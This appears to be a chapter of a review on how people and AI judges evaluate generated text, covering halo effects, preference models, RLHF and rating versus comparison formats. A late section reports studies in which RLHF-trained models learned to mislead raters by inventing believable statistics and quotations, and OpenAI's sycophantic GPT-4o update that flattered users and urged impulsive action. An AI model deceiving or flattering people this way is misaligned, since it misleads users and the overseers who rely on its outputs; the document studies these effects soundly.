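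The teachers were not reliable judges of single stories either. Their agreement (alpha) on coherence was 0.14 for human stories and 0.17 for GPT-2's, and on likability it was slightly below zero. They found coherence the hardest quality to judge in GPT-2's stories. They didn't know a machine had written these stories, so they spent time working out what the author might have meant. Some of their disagreements came from gaps in their knowledge of the world, and others arose because some teachers were stricter than others.

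Raters can differ greatly in strictness even when they put texts in a similar order. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models graded 977 Brazilian practice essays on a 1,000-point scale. All 12 correlated about equally well with the human grades (0.47 to 0.56), but the harshest model graded 219 points lower on average than the most lenient. A text that gets a 3 from one rater may get a 4 from another, so a comparison between two systems is safest when the same raters judge both.

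Karpinska and colleagues paid crowdworkers $144 and the first group of teachers $187.50 for 200 stories, a modest difference, and they recommend using experts wherever possible. The case for experts is weaker for BOOST, whose raters read single sentences of about a dozen words and had to mark the faulty part. GPT-2's text was also far weaker than that of current systems, and its errors were often obvious to a careful reader. Finding an error in a current system's text may depend more on knowledge of the subject.

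### The halo effect

Even careful experts may not judge two qualities of a text independently. In the halo effect, a person's general impression of something influences how they rate its separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were too closely correlated to be independent judgements. Similarly, a rater who likes a sentence, or is impressed by its confident tone, might also find it more sensible.

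A halo effect is one possible reason for the near-perfect correlations between criteria that Belz and colleagues noted. But they also cite a 2006 study of weather forecasts in which automatic scores correlated closely with ratings of fluency but not with ratings of accuracy. The two sets of ratings must have differed, so raters do sometimes judge criteria separately.

The best way to detect a halo is to look at texts that are good on one criterion and bad on another. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, did this for AI judges, using summaries, conversations and stories that people had already rated on several criteria. For each criterion, such as relevance, they divided the texts into a half where the human score was in line with the scores for the other criteria and a half where it was not. A judge that considers only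 relevance should match the human relevance scores equally well in both halves, while a judge that is swayed by fluency should do worse in the second.

All ten models tested did significantly worse on at least some criteria. On news summaries, when the judges reasoned before scoring, the correlation between their scores and human ratings differed between the halves by 0.20 to 0.30 on average.

Li and Chaturvedi think that the human raters were less affected, because they agreed with one another about equally well in both halves. This is weak evidence, because if a fluent summary impresses all the raters, they will overrate its relevance together and still agree. The human scores were also the standard for the AI judges, so the method could not reveal a halo effect in the human scores.

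Sunkavalli measured halo in people directly, as the correlation between a rater's scores for separate qualities that remains after a statistical model accounts for the quality of the essay. The trained human raters had values of 0.36 and 0.47 on one set of English essays and 0.53 and 0.59 on another. The AI judges' medians were lower, at 0.19 and 0.37. But when Sunkavalli analysed the human raters on their own, the values fell to between 0.00 and 0.26. Because the statistic depends so much on which other raters are included, Sunkavalli leaves open whether people or models have the stronger halo.

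### Remedies

A halo effect can arise because the answer to one question influences the answer to the next, or because the text makes a general impression that influences every answer. Most remedies address only one of these causes.

Giving each question to *separate raters* prevents one answer from influencing another. The closest test again used AI judges, which retain nothing from one call to the next. When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models score each quality in a separate call, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. About half remained, as one would expect if the text itself still made an impression. The judges in Li and Chaturvedi's main tests also scored one criterion at a time, but the other criteria still affected their scores. This could also explain why some of the very high correlations between criteria appeared even when researchers had collected the ratings separately.

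Using separate raters also makes disagreement between the two judgements harder to study. If nobody answers both questions about the same pair, a researcher can't tell whether a person who thought A more sensible also liked B better.

Reversing the order of the questions for half the raters still lets each person answer both. It lets the researcher measure order effects like those in the labelling of offensive tweets, but does not remove them. The researcher can also analyse only the answers that raters gave first, which no earlier answer can have affected, but this discards half the data.

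Telling the AI judges to ignore the other criteria is easy, but it had little effect. Across three models, the average difference between Li and Chaturvedi's two halves went from 0.183 to 0.186, from 0.161 to 0.163 and from 0.164 to 0.161. Deleting irrelevant remarks from a model's written reasoning before it gave a score worked better, but reduced the difference by only about 0.02.

People may respond better to worked examples, especially ones in which the criteria conflict. The BOOST instructions included an ungrammatical sentence about a dog that still got full marks for commonsense. Practice may help too. The teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study reported needing 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, and they asked for a detailed scoring guide. Neither study tested whether examples or practice reduce the halo effect.

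Requiring raters to mark the error makes it harder for them to lower a sentence's score merely because it is dull, since they have to point to something wrong. This may not be the only reason agreement was better in the BOOST study, where raters were also told to pay closer attention.

Li and Chaturvedi provide some indirect support. They tested FActScore, which breaks a summary into small claims and checks each against the source. Its results differed between the two halves by only 0.05 to 0.06, which was not statistically significant, while those of a general AI judge differed by 0.12 to 0.22 on the same criterion. Another method, which replaced each criterion with a list of yes-or-no questions, did not consistently improve results. The benefit therefore seems to come from checking claims against a source, not simply from asking smaller questions. This is encouraging for judgements of support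 and truth, but it helps less with common sense, because there is no source to check when judging whether a man biting a dog is plausible.

Researchers can test whichever remedy they choose by adding a few sentences on which the criteria conflict, such as "The cup drinks Maria", which is fluent but makes no sense, and "Maria pour water in cup", which makes sense despite its clumsy wording. A rater who gives the first sentence a high commonsense score, or the second a low one, is probably scoring the style.

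## What an overall preference measures, and why it can pass over errors

When a rater says which of two texts they like better, they have weighed correctness against everything else they care about, and they report only the result. An error changes that result only if the rater notices it and minds it enough to choose the other text.

### Preference as a weighted sum

A simple model of such a judgement adds up the qualities of a text, after multiplying each by its importance to the rater:

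U = w₁ · correctness + w₂ · interest + further terms

Here U is how much the rater likes the text overall, and each weight w is how much U rises when the corresponding quality rises by one point. The further terms might cover tone, layout or length. A quality the rater dislikes has a negative weight.

Suppose that text A is more correct, text B is more interesting, and they are alike in everything else. The rater prefers B if B's total is higher than A's. Subtracting one total from the other gives the condition for the less correct text to win:

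w₂ · (interest of B − interest of A) > w₁ · (correctness of A − correctness of B)

B wins when its lead in interest, times the weight of interest, is larger than its deficit in correctness, times the weight of correctness. If the texts also differ in tone or layout, B's lead in each, times the weight of that quality, is added to its weighted lead in interest.

For example, a rater might read three sentences about Maria and her kettle and score correctness and interest from 0 to 10, with a weight of 0.6 for correctness and 0.4 for interest.

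| Sentence | Correctness | Interest | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maria pours water from the kettle into a cup." | 10 | 4 | 7.6 |
| "Half asleep, Maria pours the kettle into her grandmother's chipped cup." | 9 | 8 | 8.6 |
| "Half asleep, Maria pours her grandmother into the chipped kettle." | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

The second sentence loses a point for correctness because, strictly, people, not kettles, pour water. This rater gives correctness more weight than interest, but the second sentence still scores higher than the first because its four-point lead in interest adds 1.6 to its overall score and the error subtracts only 0.6. The third sentence has the same lead in interest, but its serious error subtracts 4.8, so it scores lower than the first. This rater would still prefer a sentence with a four-point lead in interest if it trailed in correctness by less than about 2.7 points (1.6 divided by 0.6).

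If two texts are equally correct, the right-hand side is zero and the rater prefers the more interesting one, however little they care about interest. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) found something close to this in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*. They asked more than 100 disabled people to compare two sets of comments on language that demeans disabled people, one written by GPT-4o and the other compiled by the researchers from the work of disabled annotators. Participants agreed with the two sets equally but preferred GPT-4o's, mentioning its consistent narrative and accessible style.

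The model also lets us estimate how large an advantage BOOST needed from its other qualities. On the CSK-PN test set, BOOST scored 0.11 points lower than ChatGPT on commonsense but 0.23 points higher on liking. If each point of commonsense adds a full point of liking, BOOST's other qualities must have added 0.34 points more than ChatGPT's did, or about 0.29 if each point adds only half a point. Both are modest amounts on a four-point scale.

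The "correctness" in the formula is correctness as the rater sees it. If raters miss an error, it doesn't lower their overall judgement of the text, however much weight correctness has. So when people prefer the less correct of two texts, their choice alone doesn't show whether they forgave the error or never saw it.

### Where the sum breaks down

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of this model to AI judges. Each judge compared pairs of chatbot responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail, and separately chose an overall winner. The researchers then found the weights that best predicted each judge's overall choices. The weighted sums predicted about 82% of these choices, so the model is a fair approximation for AI judges. The weights differed between judges, but each judge's weights stayed much the same when the researchers refitted them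 on different halves of the data.

The model's main weakness is that it lets any quality make up for any other. Imagine a recipe for mushroom stew that is charming and beautifully laid out, and lists death caps among the ingredients. No amount of charm makes up for that. The same is true of a program that doesn't run, or a leaflet that gives the wrong dose. In such cases correctness works more like a condition than a term in a sum, and a better model would multiply the other qualities by correctness, so that a score of zero brings the total to zero. (Evaluators can impose a similar rule themselves when they combine scores.)

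Qualities can also affect one another. The sentence about pouring a grandmother into a kettle is interesting largely because it is wrong, so correcting it would make it less interesting. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that judges may rely on such interactions, which a plain sum can't represent.

The weight readers give to each quality of a text also depends on what they want from it. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots with web search and chose the better answer. Longer answers tended to win, but the link between length and winning was less than half as strong when the user wanted to look up a fact, presumably because a short answer was enough.

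### Ten kinds of error and one overall score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tried to find out how much each kind of error lowers an overall score. They used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of these texts, and the rest were reference texts from the original datasets.

One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error and answered yes or no for each:

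- harmful or offensive content
- bad grammar or spelling
- exceeding a chatbot's limits, for example by offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring the requested format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresenting information in the request
- self-contradiction

A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. They were told to imagine that they had sent the request and to say how happy they would be with the response. Nobody could take part in both groups, so the task of marking errors could not influence the overall scores.

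Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicted the overall score from the ten error marks. Each error's weight is the expected drop in the score when that error is present. The method, called Lasso, sets a weight to zero if the error adds little to the prediction. Six of the ten errors had nonzero weights. Refusal had by far the largest, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller ones. The other four errors were also the rarest, each occurring in under 1% of texts, so their zero weights don't mean that people are indifferent to harmful content or bad grammar.

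The low weight for factual errors reflects both how much people mind them (w₁) and how often they notice them, so it could be low even if w₁ is not. The regression used the errors that crowdworkers had marked, and factual errors are hard to spot. Agreement between raters was lowest for factual errors (0.64, on a scale corrected for chance) and highest for refusals (0.94), which anyone can see. If the crowdworkers missed many factual errors, some texts they passed as accurate contained errors too, and the regression would underestimate how much a factual error lowers the overall score. The people who gave overall scores were not told to look anything up, so many of them may also have missed the errors.

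A further comparison suggests that noticing errors affects the overall score. After looking for errors, the error checkers also gave each text an overall score. For almost every kind of error, their scores followed the error marks more closely than the other group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues conclude that looking for specific errors changes how people judge overall quality. Part of the difference may arise simply because a person's score is likely to match their own error marks better than another person's marks.

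To test whether people were paying attention, the researchers included some mismatched texts, which came from the same model as the other text in the pair but answered a different request. Raters gave the mismatched text a lower overall score more than 97% of the time. The error checkers rightly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory. Answering the wrong request doesn't make a text false, and the instructions told checkers to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which people formed a bad first impression and then expected to find errors.

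### Confident errors

If a bad impression makes people see errors that aren't there, a good impression might make them miss real ones. Hosking and colleagues tested this by varying the tone of the texts. They gave the models hidden instructions to respond either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". They used other instructions to make the language simpler or more complex. This produced 1,500 new texts. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated overall quality, marked errors, and judged how assertive and complex each text was.

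A change of tone might also change how many errors a text actually contains. The three researchers therefore checked 300 of the texts themselves, as the "expert" standard. The table shows the share of texts in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

| Tone of text | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresentations: crowdworkers | Misrepresentations: researchers |
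|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers found the most factual errors in the cautious texts and the fewest in the assertive ones, while the researchers found the opposite. The crowdworkers marked about one factual error for every eleven that the researchers found in assertive texts, but more than one for every two in cautious texts. The cautious texts may really have contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

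The researchers' labels are an imperfect standard, since the researchers knew what they were testing and describe the labels as not strictly unbiased. The samples are also small. The 300 texts are spread over five styles, so each percentage is based on about 60 texts, and the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% amounts to only a handful of errors. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be explained by sample size. Unless the researchers were far too strict, crowdworkers clearly missed most of the errors in assertive texts.

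Assertive texts also tended to score higher for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, because people may call a text assertive when they think it is good. The hidden instructions are better evidence because the researchers controlled them. Texts written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher than those written without one, and those written under the cautious instruction scored lowest. But the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so people may have disliked the refusals more than the hesitant tone.

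These findings concern the models and crowdworkers of 2023, and later work qualifies them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested features of style one at a time by having a model rewrite responses to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as constant as possible. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs for each feature. On average, they chose the exaggerated version slightly less often the more it had of the feature (a correlation of −0.12). So not every superficial feature sways people, although the study did not test assertiveness.

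Recent AI judges also still have difficulty noticing errors. When two of the judges in the study by Cao and colleagues chose different winners, they still agreed about 84% of the time on which response had more of a given attribute, but only 64% of the time when that attribute was factual accuracy.

### Wrong answers that people prefer

Programming questions provide a clear test because experts can establish whether an answer is wrong. Kabir and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. Participants in their user study preferred the human answer in most cases, but they preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time because it was comprehensive and well written. Participants overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39%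 of the time.

People may also prefer a wrong answer because it agrees with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed existing records of which of two chatbot responses people had preferred, and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of the choice. People sometimes preferred a convincingly written response that told users what they wanted to hear over a correct one. Agreement can raise a response's weighted sum both because it is pleasant and because a rater who already holds a mistaken belief will think the response correct.

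However, people in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the more sycophantic response only about half the time. The test questions expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy, so the result concerns excessive agreement on matters of taste and is little evidence about agreement with false claims.

Citations can make a text seem more reliable without making it so. Miroyan and colleagues used an AI system to check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited web page supported the claim beside it. They estimated how strongly different kinds of citation were associated with winning a vote. Their Bradley–Terry statistical model is again a weighted sum, in which each difference between two answers raises or lowers the odds that one wins. The weight was 0.285 for citations that supported the claim and 0.273 for citations that were irrelevant to it. If these weights are per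 standard deviation, an increase of one standard deviation in either kind would raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even vote from 50% to about 57%.

The researchers stress that these are correlations. An answer with many irrelevant citations may have won for another reason, such as being more thorough. But if users had been opening the links and marking answers down for bad ones, answers with irrelevant citations should have done noticeably worse than answers with supporting ones.

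*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from different raters, 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. They made 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions and, once length and content were controlled for, slightly preferred answers with fewer citations. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, raters with doctoral-level training also penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list.

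Differences in expertise, access to the sources or the type of question could each explain why the two studies differ. They also measured different things, since Hou and colleagues counted citations but didn't check whether the sources supported the claims. Still, extra citations don't impress every audience, and researchers who know the literature may find them distracting.

### Where preference and correctness agree

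Much of the evidence suggests that people generally prefer correct text, despite some striking cases in which they preferred text that was wrong. In the BOOST study, training for commonsense also made people like the sentences more. In the 2023 experiment on error types, raters almost always marked down the mismatched texts. Search Arena users were less satisfied when Miroyan and colleagues secretly entered a model without web search, which had to answer questions about current events from memory.

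Preferences can reflect faults that a simple fact check might miss. Answers that cited Wikipedia tended to lose in Search Arena. When the researchers read some of these answers, they found that the cited articles were often too broad for the question or, as with a query about sports news, out of date.

The weighted sum explains why the two judgements often agree. Most people give correctness a positive weight, so a large and obvious difference in correctness usually decides their preference. A system that is better in one respect is also often better in others, in which case both judgements favour the same text. The judgements are most likely to disagree when two systems make similar numbers of errors, the errors are hard to see, and the styles differ. Such comparisons will probably become more common as systems improve, because obvious errors become rarer.

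### When preferences become a training target

Developers also use preferences to train language models, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first collect many human choices between pairs of responses. They then train a reward model to score each response, so that the one people chose tends to score higher. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

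The errors that raters pass over matter more when their preferences are used for training. A preference for confident mistakes distorts one comparison in an evaluation, whereas training shifts the language model towards whatever raises the score. The rater described earlier gives correctness a weight of 0.6 and interest a weight of 0.4. Removing a one-point error raises that rater's liking by 0.6 if they notice the difference, and by nothing if they don't. Making the response two points more interesting raises it by 0.8 in either case. Training on this rater's choices therefore consistently rewards the model for becoming more engaging, but not for removing errors that the rater can't see.

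Reward models can also exaggerate the preferences of the people they learn from, apparently turning a slight preference in the data into a strong one. In one collection of training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people chose a response with a list or similar structure over one without 65.5% of the time, but chose the response with jargon only 54.4% of the time. Yet reward models trained on the collection strongly favored jargon in the rewritten pairs, and their choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. Across all five features of style, the correlation with the reward model's choice was +0.36, compared with −0.12 for people.

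In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers more convincing. In one experiment, a small, seven-billion-parameter language model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with a reward model based on users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a site later renamed LMArena. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, rather than how much they liked it.

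After training, the share of answers that people accepted as correct rose by 9.4 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. People accepted 70.2% of wrong answers, up from 46.7%. The model learned to argue more consistently and to invent more believable evidence, such as statistics and quotations. Wen and colleagues report similar results with a reward model made for the task and in a programming experiment, where the model was rewarded for passing two simple tests.

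The time limit probably made the raters easier to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The researchers took the limit from earlier studies. Elsewhere, they criticise crowdsourced feedback on chatbots because it often comes from untrained users who spend only about a minute on it.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* After reviewing the code, they concluded that major bugs may explain many of the findings. The bugs, they say, made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.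 The experiments by Wen and colleagues are therefore weak evidence about how large the effect is in ordinary training, although the reasoning behind them still holds.

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become markedly sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

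OpenAI had made several changes at once, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and it noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. Its standard tests had looked good before release, and users in a trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

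This account comes from the company and doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, which also rated single responses rather than comparing two. But the sequence of events fits the weighted sum well. Adding a reward for being liked reduced the relative weight of everything else, and further testing whether users liked the result couldn't reveal the problem.

### Whether to ask an unguided question

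Given these problems, researchers disagree about whether to ask people for an overall preference without telling them what to consider. Defenders see the lack of guidance as a strength. Miroyan and colleagues argue that only the person who wrote a question knows what they wanted from the answer. They treat the winning response as the one that suited the user better, and don't claim that it was correct. Users decide how much a clear layout matters compared with an extra detail, so the researcher doesn't have to guess. Hou and colleagues add that preferences let models learn behaviour that is hard to specify, but that nobody, perhaps not even the person who made a given choice, knows the reason for it.

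To check that users weren't voting at random, Miroyan's team had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so the votes clearly weren't all random. The remaining disagreement could mean that users knew something about their own needs that the experts didn't, or that many users voted carelessly.

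Critics object that raters asked for an overall preference each end up answering a different question. Sabour, Zheng and Huang (2021) make this argument in *CEM*, where they evaluate a chatbot that uses commonsense knowledge to respond with empathy. They argue that raters who simply choose the better response may consider aspects other than those the researchers want to study. They therefore asked raters separately which response in each pair was more coherent, which was more empathetic, and which was more informative.

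Even with more specific questions, raters in Sabour and colleagues' study agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.41 to 0.57). The study didn't also ask for an overall preference, so it doesn't show that guidance improved agreement. On informativeness, their system had no significant lead over a rival whose responses were about a third longer. They suspect that some raters treated longer responses as more informative. Raters can therefore interpret even a named criterion in different ways.

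A small human study by Cao and colleagues illustrates the critics' concern. In one case, a user asks a chatbot for a reminder in 30 minutes to pick up milk. Response A explains that the chatbot has no concept of response time and offers instructions for setting an alarm. Response B promises to remind the user. All seven raters said that A was more open about its limitations and that B was more direct, but three preferred A overall and four preferred B.

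Different weights alone can produce such a split. Suppose that every rater sees A as three points more correct and B as four points more appealing, and that each rater's two weights add up to 1. Anyone who gives correctness a weight below about 0.57 will choose B. Three raters who give correctness a weight of 0.7 and four who give it 0.5 would split as these seven did, even though they agree about both responses.

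But the raters may also have disagreed about whether the chatbot can send reminders. Response B is helpful if it can, but otherwise makes a false promise. The researchers asked about openness and directness, not whether the promise was true. Raters who chose B may have believed it, in which case the split reflects different views of the facts rather than different priorities.

The same pattern appeared across the study's 23 cases, where pairs of raters agreed 92% of the time on the attributes but only 62% of the time on the overall winner. The researchers had picked most of the cases because AI judges disagreed about them, so the gap is probably much smaller for ordinary pairs. In another case, a user asks whether 1 + 1 is 11. Six of the seven raters called one reply more rigorous, but only one rater chose it as the overall winner. Most preferred a playful reply that called 11 clever but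 mathematically wrong. They evidently thought the user was joking.

Raters differ in how much weight they give each aspect of a text. A company that wants to know which version of a chatbot its users will choose needs the result to reflect those differences, and a four-to-three split accurately shows that people are divided. The differences are a problem for a researcher who wants to know whether a system makes sense, or why it lost, because a change in the result may come from a change in the raters. BOOST's questionnaire took a middle course by listing aspects to consider but letting each rater decide how to weigh them.

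The defenders' argument is also stronger for some raters than for others. In Search Arena, voters have asked the question themselves and will use the answer. A crowdworker who reads a sentence about sunglasses has no use for it and can only imagine what someone else might want. The crowdworker's preference is still real, but he or she may weigh the text's qualities differently from someone who needs it.

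## How comparing two texts differs from rating each one

People may answer the same question differently when they see two texts together than when they see one at a time. To measure this effect, evaluators have to ask the same question both ways, changing only the format.

### Turning comparisons into scores

A rating experiment gives each system a score directly. A comparison experiment gives only wins and losses. With two systems, the win rate is enough to show which did better. Ten systems make 45 possible pairings, and if evaluators collect only some of them, a system may owe a high win rate to weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each system a score, s, that fits the following formula as closely as possible:

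P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(sB − sA))

P is the probability that a rater chooses A's text over B's, and e is a constant, about 2.718. P is one half when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so evaluators can set any one system's score to zero.

Suppose A beats B in 75 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 60 of 100. The odds that A beats B are 3 to 1, and the difference between their scores is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. The odds that B beats C are 1.5 to 1, which gives a difference of about 0.41. If C's score is 0, B's is 0.41 and A's is 1.50. The model can also predict how A would do against C, although the two were never compared. The odds that A beats C are 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1, so A should win about 82% of the time.

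The prediction assumes that one number can describe each system's strength against every opponent, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must usually beat C. Real preferences can break this rule when different qualities stand out in different pairs. A might beat B for being clearer, B might beat C for being funnier, and C might beat A for being more accurate. If each of these winners were preferred 60% of the time, the model would give all three systems the same score and wrongly predict an even split in every pair. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, looked for such inconsistencies in the choices of two AI judges. After choosing A over B and B over C, one judge failed to choose A over C in 7.6% of cases and the other in 10.8%.

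The model also doesn't include differences between raters. A 75% win rate for A could mean that every rater picks A three times out of four, or that three quarters of the raters always pick A and the rest never do. The basic version doesn't allow ties, although researchers have extended it to include them.

### The objection to averaged ratings

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that averaging scores on a scale relies on strong assumptions about raters, which evaluators rarely state, although it looks simpler than comparing texts and seems to assume less. The following invented scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, illustrate why these assumptions matter.

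| | Score for A | Score for B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 | 4 | A |
| Rater 2 | 4 | 3 | A |
| Rater 3 | 1 | 5 | B |
| Mean | 3.33 | 4.00 | |

B has the higher mean, yet two of the three raters prefer A. One argument for using the mean is that it reflects how strongly each rater prefers a text, which a vote count discards. Raters 1 and 2 each prefer A by one point, while rater 3 prefers B by four. If only rater 3 noticed that A recommends a dangerous dose, B should be judged the better text.

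This reply works only if a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale and to every rater. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky doubt both. A scale ranks texts, but a rater may see a much bigger difference between 1 and 2 than between 4 and 5. They cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers treated the steps as equal and only one justified doing so. Raters also use scales differently. Rater 3 may give 1s and 5s freely, while the others rarely go below 3. If rater 3's four-point gap reflects a preference no stronger than a 1.5-point gap would from the others, A should win after all.

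Giving everyone the same scale doesn't solve this. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky draw on a proof by Craig Boutilier that averaging people's scores is safe if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outcomes and gives those outcomes the same numbers. Evaluators might meet these conditions in machine translation by showing raters a perfect translation and a hopeless one, but they can't for stories, because there is no single best story.

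Whole-number scales can rank two systems in the wrong order, even with a single rater who treats the steps between scores as equal. Suppose the rater's liking for a text can take any value from 0 to 5, and the rater rounds it up to the next whole number. System X writes two texts that the rater values at 2.9 each, and system Y writes one valued at 3.1 and one at 2.1. The rater likes X's texts more on average (2.9 against 2.6), but X's scores of 3 and 3 average 3, while Y's scores of 4 and 3 average 3.5. Rounding can reverse the order only if the true averages are less than a point apart, which is common when researchers compare a new system with the best existing one.

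Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose having raters read several texts from each of two systems, then estimate the chance, from 0 to 100%, that one system is the better writer. In a test with 90 crowdworkers and stories by people and four sizes of GPT-3, this method produced all five expected results, such as a preference for each model over the next smaller one. Averaged ratings produced only two of the five. Unexpectedly, they were also higher for the largest model's stories than for the human ones. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think this result is probably wrong, because earlier work had found that people couldn't tell the two apart. But people may prefer one kind of story without knowing who wrote it, so the ratings may have been right on this point.

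### Strength of preference

Comparisons have the opposite weakness, since they normally record which text won but not by how much. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that a system can win more than half its comparisons and still be the worse choice if it occasionally fails catastrophically.

The Bradley–Terry model infers how much better a system is from how often it wins, but people can agree unanimously about a trivial difference. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two pairs of responses. In the first, the responses are identical except that one has an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both pairs, so Bradley–Terry would treat the two improvements as equally important. They prove that no training method that uses only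 wins and losses can always find the model its developer would most prefer.

Whitfill and Slocum suggest asking raters how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five people gave more than 25,000 such judgements, and said that adding a price took only about 6–10% longer than just choosing the better response. The price was high in one case where the worse response was just an error code, and low in another where both answers were accurate but one was more formal and informative. Nobody actually paid, and a dollar may mean more to one rater than to another. To adjust for this difference between raters, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's prices by how widely that person's prices vary. That puts the prices on a common scale, but it can't show whether one person cares more than another.

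Raters who compare two texts can also say how large the difference is, as they did in one of the earliest direct tests of comparison against individual rating. Whether an evaluation measures strength of preference therefore depends only partly on which format it uses.

### People judging the same texts in both formats

*Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (Belz and Kow, 2010) reports three pairs of experiments. In each pair, people judged the same systems' texts on the same two criteria, in one experiment by rating single texts and in the other by moving a slider towards the better of two texts. The further they moved it, the stronger the preference. The texts were weather forecasts, short descriptions of furniture and faces, and Wikipedia introductions in which systems had chosen how to refer to people.

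The table shows how many differences between systems were statistically significant and how closely raters agreed on the systems' ranking (Kendall's W, where 1 means perfect agreement).

| Texts and criterion | Significant differences: ratings | Significant differences: comparisons | Agreement: ratings | Agreement: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia: clarity | 19 of 45 | 26 of 45 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
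| Wikipedia: fluency | 27 of 45 | 24 of 45 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Weather: clarity | 24 of 55 | 34 of 55 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Weather: readability | 23 of 55 | 32 of 55 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Descriptions: clarity | 7 of 28 | 19 of 28 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Descriptions: fluency | 15 of 28 | 22 of 28 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Comparisons improved agreement on clarity in all three cases but made little difference to agreement on fluency. They usually revealed more differences between systems, but the weather and description experiments collected 2.5 and 3.5 times as many judgements in the comparison format, which makes differences easier to detect. In the Wikipedia experiments, the only ones with equal numbers of judgements, comparisons did better on clarity and slightly worse on fluency, possibly because raters compared every system with the original human text and never with another system.

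The ratings of furniture and face descriptions also illustrate the objection to averaging. Raters placed each description on an unmarked line from worst to best, and clarity scores varied more with the rater than with the system. The raters still ranked the systems fairly similarly on fluency, so they seem to have had similar opinions but used different parts of the line.

A finer scale might explain some of the advantage of sliders. *RankME* (Novikova et al., 2018) tested scale and comparison separately, using 300 texts from three systems. Crowdworkers scored the texts on a six-point scale, gave each a number relative to a reference sentence (twice the number if it was twice as good), or gave such numbers while also ranking the systems' texts against one another. When each criterion had its own task, agreement on naturalness rose from 0.12 with the six-point scale to 0.27 with the relative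 numbers and 0.42 when ranking was added. Agreement on overall quality rose from 0.41 to 0.60 and then 0.68.

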